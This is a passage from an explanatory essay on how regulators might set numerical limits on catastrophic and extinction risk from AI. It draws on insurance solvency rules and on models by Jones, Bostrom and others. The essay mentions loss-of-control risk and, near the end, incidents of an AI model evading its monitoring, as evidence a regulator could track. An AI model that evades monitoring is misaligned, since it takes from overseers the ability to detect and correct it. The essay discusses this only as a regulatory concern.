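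The limit for the whole world is therefore the one that matters, and someone has to divide it among developers. Insurance regulators don't face this problem because a new insurer doesn't use up anyone else's 0.5%. A new AI developer would need a share of the world's 0.01%, which existing developers would have to give up. Regulators could let developers trade their shares, so that those able to reduce risk cheaply would reduce it most. To allow this, regulators would have to measure each developer's risk accurately enough to know how much of its share it could sell.

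### What could anchor the number

An AI regulator has no credit ratings or trial run to use, so it would have to start from expert opinion. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. If those estimates are right, adopting existing practice as the standard would mean accepting five to ten times the 1% allowed for a century in the example above. Nobody chose that level of risk, and the estimates come from opinions rather than a record of failures.

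The Commission's trial run is worth copying, but every option should have a number. A regulator could publish three candidate limits, say 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 a year, and ask each developer what it would have to do to meet each one and how much that would cost. Developers would have a reason to exaggerate the costs, but the regulator could use large differences between their answers to decide what to investigate.

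Stelling and colleagues recommend that developers state the maximum risk they accept in each area as a probability and a severity, separately from the indicators they use to monitor that risk. Solvency II similarly separates its 0.5% limit from the shocks that help to estimate whether an insurer meets it. A capability threshold combines the limit and the indicator, so when a developer changes the threshold, outsiders can't tell whether it has learned something new about the model or decided to accept more risk.

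### Pricing a loss nobody survives

The cost formula used earlier for insurers, $P = c/w$, gives the best probability of ruin, where $c$ is the yearly cost of capital and $w$ is the weight on each euro of unpaid claims. The table keeps $c$ at 6% and raises $w$.

| Weight | Best yearly probability | Where that probability appears |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 in 200 | The EU's standard for insurers |
| 600 | 1 in 10,000 | A total of 1% over a century |
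| 6,000 | 1 in 100,000 | Wasil and colleagues' illustrative limit for loss of control (no period stated) |
| 6 million | 1 in 100 million | Russell's proposed limit for loss of control |

The formula shows how large a weight someone needs to defend a very low limit, but it can't justify a limit on extinction. It assumes that an extra euro of capital pays a euro of claims in every ruinous year. After extinction that euro would pay nobody, so the benefit of holding it is zero, even with a weight of 6 million.

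Money can reduce the harm from extinction only if someone spends it beforehand on making extinction less likely. Let $x$ be spending on prevention, $p(x)$ the remaining chance of extinction and $L$ the value of everything that would be lost. The best spending makes this total as small as possible:

$$x + p(x)\,L$$

A government should keep spending on prevention until one more euro reduces the expected loss, $p(x)\,L$, by only one euro. The probability it should tolerate is the value of $p(x)$ at that point, which depends on both how well prevention works and how bad extinction would be.

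Jones values $L$ using the roughly $10 million per life that American agencies apply to safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the yearly US output per person of about $85,000. A yearly extinction risk of 0.01% would cost each American the equivalent of $1,000 a year. If five developers each posed a 0.5% risk, the cost would be about $250,000 per person, almost three times output per person. As a rough test of a proposed limit, the AI it permits should bring benefits worth at least the cost of the risk.

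His main example starts with a 1% extinction risk over ten years. It assumes that half of this risk is unavoidable and that spending a whole year's output on prevention would remove half of the rest. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of output every year for the decade, which by his formula would cut the risk to about 0.67%. Spending at least 1% of output was worthwhile in most of the other cases he tried, and the exceptions mainly combined a low risk with ineffective prevention. For comparison, he estimates that the United States gave up nearly 4% of its output in response to Covid-19, which had a death rate of about 0.3%.

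None of these figures includes future generations, and including them would justify spending more. The weakest input is the effectiveness of prevention, for which Jones had to assume a wide range. He also assumes that someone will develop the AI, so his 0.67% is the risk left after sensible spending, not necessarily a risk worth taking.

### How much risk AI's benefits could justify

Jones had asked that question two years earlier. In the simpler model of *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, and each year of using it carries a 1% chance of extinction. He values a year of life in the United States at about six times what an average person consumes in a year. The risk from another year of AI is therefore equivalent to losing 6% of a year's consumption (1% of six), which is less than the 10% gain, so using AI for another year is worthwhile. As people get richer,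 a year of life becomes worth more relative to consumption, and they should stop using AI once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption.

The stopping point depends on how quickly the benefit of extra money shrinks as people get richer. If AI carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction and every doubling of consumption improves life by the same amount, people should use AI for 40 years. They would become 55 times richer and run a 33% total risk of extinction. If each doubling improves life by half as much as the one before, they should stop after four and a half years, 57% richer, having run a 4% risk. With a yearly risk of 2%, they shouldn't start at all. Jones calls the 1% and 2% figures "completely made up".

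In his second model, society takes a single gamble on AI. If society survives, growth rises from 2% to 10% a year, or consumption immediately becomes unlimited. AI may also halve the death rate, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table gives the highest extinction risk worth accepting.

| Value of each doubling of consumption, compared with the last | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Unlimited consumption | Unlimited consumption and longer lives |
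|---|---|---|---|---|
| About the same | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| Half | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| A quarter | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

In the lower two rows, even unlimited wealth justifies only a small risk, because money soon stops improving people's lives. Longer lives justify a much larger risk, because they are the same kind of benefit that extinction would take away. Giving more weight to the future lowers the acceptable risk towards zero if lives don't get longer, but can raise it above 90% if they do, because future generations would live longer too.

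The model compares taking the gamble now with never taking it, which makes the right-hand figures look more permissive than they are. If developers could deliver the same medicine ten years later at a tenth of the risk, taking the gamble now would only bring it ten years sooner. Jones acknowledges that waiting may be better when safety work can still lower the risk.

### Bostrom's case for an early launch

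In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom accounts for the harm of delaying superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human abilities. He compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from ageing and disease, and he expects a successful superintelligence to prevent most of those deaths.

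His simplest model gives people 40 more years without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, the life expectancy of someone who always had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching immediately gives people longer lives on average than never launching if the risk of extinction, $x$, satisfies

$$(1-x)\times 1{,}400 > 40$$

which means any risk below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the cutoff would be 33%.

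In the version with waiting, about 2.5% of people die each year before the launch, while safety research steadily reduces the risk. Rearranging Bostrom's solution for the best launch date gives the risk at which waiting stops being worthwhile:

$$P^* = \frac{m_0 - m_1}{m_0 + r}$$

Here $m_0$ is the yearly death rate before the launch (2.5%), $m_1$ is the rate after a successful one (0.07%), and $r$ measures the speed of safety progress. If research cuts the risk by a fraction $g$ each year, $r$ equals $-\ln(1-g)$. Like $c/w$, the formula compares a burden with the benefit it brings, but the burden is now a year of delay.

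| Yearly cut in risk from safety research | Launch once the risk is down to | Wait if it starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

The starting risk affects how long to wait but not the risk at which to launch. On these assumptions, no fixed limit is right for every situation. A limit of 1% would be right if research cut the risk by 90% a year and far too strict if it cut the risk by 10%. Bostrom also tried a version in which people value the near future more, life after the launch is twice as good, and extra years gradually lose value. The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* show that the launch risks hardly change for starting risks of 20% or more. They are about 18–22% if research cuts the risk by 10% a year, 4% if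 it cuts the risk by 50%, and 1.3% if it cuts the risk by 90%.

Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once developers have the finished system to study, so he favours building that system quickly and then pausing, often for months or a few years, before full deployment. He warns that a badly designed pause could move the work to less careful countries or turn into a permanent ban, and says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

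His strongest point is that delay also harms people. A regulator who holds back a cure for ageing to reduce a risk from 2% to 1% is choosing for people who will die in the meantime. People who are old, sick or poor have the least to lose from an early launch, and a regulator staffed by healthy, comfortable people could easily overlook them.

### The objections to high limits

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom counts only people alive today, and mostly their well-being rather than what they want. Many people want humanity to continue after their own deaths. Häggström doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000. He also criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent, and argues that developers should have the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population before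 building superintelligence.

In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one critic pointed out that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that he doesn't think only the interests of living people matter, and that he wanted to examine one part of a complicated question at a time. Another participant defended the approach, noting that most people care far more about living relatives than distant descendants, and cited a study in which people didn't rate extinction as uniquely bad when asked directly.

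Even people who care only about those alive today have a reason to distrust the 97%. Bostrom notes that his extinction risk can also represent the expected share of the population that would die. On that reading, under his simplest model, it would be worth accepting a treatment that killed 96% of humanity and let everyone else live for 1,400 years. Hardly anyone would accept this, so average life expectancy can't be the only test. Jones acknowledges a similar weakness in his models, which treat a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. He expects many people to disagree and want a stricter cutoff.

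The biggest disagreement is over whose lives to count. Bostrom's 2003 work found that if future generations count, even a very long delay can be worthwhile when it lowers the risk of extinction. Depending on who is counted, the acceptable risk in these models runs from almost zero to 97%, a far wider range than the insurance experiments gave. A legislature can use economic models to work out what its values imply, but it has to choose those values itself. A public limit should reflect people's concern for their descendants, which Bostrom's later analysis left out, as well as the deaths caused by delay, which many proposals for very low limits ignore.

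### Capital, early intervention and compensation

A solvency rule makes an insurer's owners put up capital that absorbs losses before policyholders lose anything. AI developers have capital too, but nobody sets the amount according to the harm they could cause. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) examines whether an AI disaster could bankrupt a frontier developer and leave it unable to pay its victims. If it could, the developer would have the same incentive to take risks as an insurer's owners have under limited liability.

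Trout would deal with this by copying the rules for nuclear power. Developers would have to pay for the harm from a Critical AI Occurrence even if they had not been careless. Victims could claim only from the developer, which would reduce lawsuits. The law would cap the total, and every developer would have to buy insurance for it. Trout sets out several reasons for making insurance compulsory:

- Developers that could go bankrupt don't take the full harm into account.
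- The most successful developers may be the ones that most underestimate the danger, and a premium would make them pay for it in advance.
- If careful developers could opt out, insurers would be left with the riskiest ones and would have to charge more.

The cap keeps premiums affordable, and Trout doubts that raising it far above about $200 billion would make developers any more careful. At $10 million a life, $200 billion would compensate for 20,000 deaths. A catastrophe that killed a million people would cost fifty times as much. Trout expects governments to cover losses too large for any insurer, but a government can do that only if it and its taxpayers survive.

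*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests ways to raise more money. Developers could insure one another through a non-profit insurer they own together. Insurers could sell catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose their money if a disaster happens. If one developer still couldn't pay, the rest of the industry would share that developer's debt. This last layer resembles a guarantee scheme and has the same weakness: a disaster that ruined confidence in AI could leave every developer short of money at once.

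The insurers would also need a different capital rule. Suppose an insurer's only policy pays €100 billion after an AI catastrophe that has a 0.4% chance of happening each year. The policy's 99.5% value-at-risk is zero because the chance of a payout is below 0.5%. A pure value-at-risk standard would therefore require no capital for the policy, and the insurer would fail if the catastrophe happened. Regulators would have to make the insurer hold most of the €100 billion or pass the risk on.

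Early intervention is more promising, because it can prevent harm that money can't repair. In place of the SCR and the MCR, an AI regulator could require extra safeguards at one level of estimated risk and stop training or deployment at a higher one. The best time to act may be between a model's training and its release, which is also when Bostrom thinks a pause would achieve most.

Supervisors give an insurer months to recover because it can usually go on paying claims in the meantime. An AI model could become dangerous within one training run, or cross both levels between two tests, as an insurer with heavy-tailed losses often does. The regulator would therefore need the power to stop a developer first and ask for a plan afterwards. Even that would come too late if anyone could already download the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, because the developer can't recall copies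 from other people's computers. An insurer's existing business can still be wound down, since it can stop selling policies and pay off the old ones.

### What could replace failure data

If the limit were 0.01% a year, it would take about 30,000 years without a catastrophe to show, at the usual 5% significance level, that the risk was below it. If the catastrophe in question were extinction, people could only ever observe a clean record, however high the risk. Regulators would therefore need other evidence to judge whether the limit was being met.

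Trout expects insurers to model the causes of a catastrophe step by step, as nuclear insurers do, because there are too few past cases to estimate the risk by counting them. Nuclear insurers also inspect plants. The US nuclear industry's own inspection body once got a power company's two top executives fired by telling the company's board and the federal regulator about warnings the executives had ignored. An insurer's price would also be useful evidence of the risk. An insurer that charged $500 million a year for $100 billion of cover would probably put the annual chance of a full payout below 0.5%. Prices would not reflect the risk of extinction, because an insurer has no reason to charge for a claim it will never have to pay.

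In April 2026, Levy and Perl, in *Bounding the Black Box*, proposed testing AI systems against a failure rate fixed in advance. Their method has four steps:

1. A public authority sets the highest acceptable failure rate and the range of inputs it applies to.
2. Testers make many small random changes to sample inputs, such as adding glare to photographs of pedestrians.
3. They record how confident the system is in its best wrong answer, and estimate from this how often it would make a mistake.
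4. The system passes if the upper end of the estimate is below the limit.

This could work for a car's automatic brakes, their example. It wouldn't cover most routes to an AI catastrophe, because the method leaves out deliberate attacks and anything outside the chosen range of inputs. It also estimates rare failures by fitting a normal distribution to the confidence scores, and Frezal criticised this kind of extrapolation from ordinary to extreme cases in insurance. Levy and Perl report that language models often fail the check for a normal distribution when testers add typing errors, although in one comparison the estimates were still within 0.2 percentage points of the true value.

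Showing that a system meets a very low limit also takes enormous samples. With the statistical bound they use, showing with 99% confidence that a failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 230 million samples, even if the estimated failure rate is zero. For the limit of 1 in a billion they propose for brakes, it takes about 2 billion billion samples.

A regulator could instead check the less extreme predictions of each developer's risk model, as supervisors could do with insurers' 1-in-10 losses. Each developer would predict how many serious incidents of certain kinds it would have in the next year, such as an AI model evading its monitoring or helping with a forbidden request. If it predicted two and had twenty, the regulator would have good reason to reject its estimate for catastrophes. As in insurance, an accurate prediction would be weaker evidence in the estimate's favor.

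### Who should set the number

Levy and Perl argue that an acceptable failure rate is a value judgment that can't be determined by testing, and that an authority shouldn't leave it to the developer. They compare it to a speed limit, which reflects how many accidents a society will accept in return for faster travel. The table compares their proposal with insurance and with current practice in AI.

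| | EU insurers | AI developers now | Levy and Perl's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the limit | The European Parliament and national governments | Each developer | A public authority |
| How they state it | 0.5% a year | Mostly in words, such as "acceptable" | A probability, published before testing |
| Who checks it | Supervisors | Mainly the developer, with some outside evaluators | Anyone qualified to repeat the test |
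| Who can change it | Lawmakers | The developer | The authority |

The proposal requires the authority to choose the number through a public process that it can defend to the people affected, but doesn't otherwise explain how to choose it. Such a process isn't enough, because EU lawmakersaddopted the 0.5% limit for insurers publicly and still didn't know what a stricter standard would cost or prevent.

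Elected legislatures have the best claim to set the limit, as Starr argued, but each represents only its own country. If three governments each allowed their developers a total risk of 0.01% a year, everyone in the world would face about 0.03% a year, including people who can't vote in any of the three countries. The worldwide consent that Häggström wants would solve this in principle, but no existing institution could ask for it.

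International insurance supervision is a more modest model: the IAIS agreed on a common target for large insurance groups and left national supervisors to apply it. For AI, governments would also have to agree on how to divide the total allowed risk, which is harder because each would want a larger share for its own developers. A country that refused to join could use up the whole limit by itself.

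Whoever sets the number also needs some control over the rules for calculating it. Otherwise an AI limit could loosen while the number stayed the same, as happened with Britain's 1-in-200 standard. This could happen if a regulator narrowed the definition of a catastrophe, left some developers out of the total, or accepted more optimistic estimates of how well safeguards work. A legislature could guard against this by requiring the regulator to publish, with each such change, an estimate of how much it adds to the total risk.
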